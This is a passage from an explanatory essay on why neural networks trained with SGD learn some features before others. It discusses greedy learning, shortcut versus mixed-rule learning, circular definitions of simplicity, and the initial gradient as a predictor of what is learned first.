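*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an informal write-up of a summer 2023 project, offers an explanation for such cases. It argues that SGD is greedy, meaning that it takes whatever lowers the loss now and then refines it, even if a shorter solution exists elsewhere. Two circuits (parts of a network that each perform one task) with 10 parameters each are easier to find than one with 20, provided each lowers the loss by itself.

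As a rough illustration, suppose each parameter has a one in two chance of being right. Guessing 10 correct parameters takes about 1,000 attempts, so finding two such sets in turn takes about 2,000, but finding all 20 together takes about a million. Similarly, staircase functions are easier to learn than parities because each step reduces the error separately. In modular division, memorising individual answers lowers the training loss immediately, while neither number alone provides any information about the result.

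A greedy learner may also adopt several rules for the same task. In one experiment, each image combined a digit and a pattern that both indicated the label. The researchers chose a pattern task about as complex as the digit task, and the network learned both at similar rates. It would continue after learning one rule because the second can still reduce the loss. Suppose there are ten classes, and each rule gives the correct label with certainty on 90% of the images and equal probability to every class on the rest. One rule alone then has an average loss of 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23. If the two rules fail independently, using both reduces the loss to 0.023.

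When digits were stacked on photographs, by contrast, networks learned the digit and ignored the photograph. The digit was much easier to learn and left almost no error to correct. If learning is greedy, then, a network should learn a single shortcut when one cue is both easy and nearly perfect, and a mixture of rules when several cues are about equally easy and each fails on different examples.

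Not all observations fit the idea that SGD finds circuits one at a time. In a network trained on modular addition, circuits often formed in groups of two or three, which would be unlikely if SGD found each one separately.

### When "simple" means "learned first"

If a feature counts as simple because networks learn it early, then it is true by definition that networks learn simple features first. The compression experiments come close to this circularity because they measure a rule's description length by the extra loss the network accumulates while learning the rule from larger and larger training sets. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples.

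Their prediction is still informative, because they measured how hard each feature was to learn with the others shuffled and then predicted the outcome when the features competed. It does not explain why the network learns colour more easily than shape. Murali and colleagues' prediction depth has the same limitation, since it also comes from trained networks.

Measures of simplicity that do not depend on training avoid circular reasoning, but each has exceptions. The parity of many inputs has a very short description, yet gradient descent learns it late or not at all. A rule that depends on a single faint pixel has interaction order 1, but SGD learned it after the shape of the digit.

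The size of the gradient at the start of training is a better candidate. You can calculate it from the data and the initial weights before training, so using it as an explanation is not circular. In the exclusive-or example, with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the cue's weight starts to grow about ten times as fast as the interaction part. The gradient also depends on the rival causes. For instance, the cue has no gradient if the network uses squaring units and no bias terms.

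However, the initial gradient describes only the beginning of training, and its effect depends on the optimiser. With Muon, a feature with a large gradient gets little or no head start.
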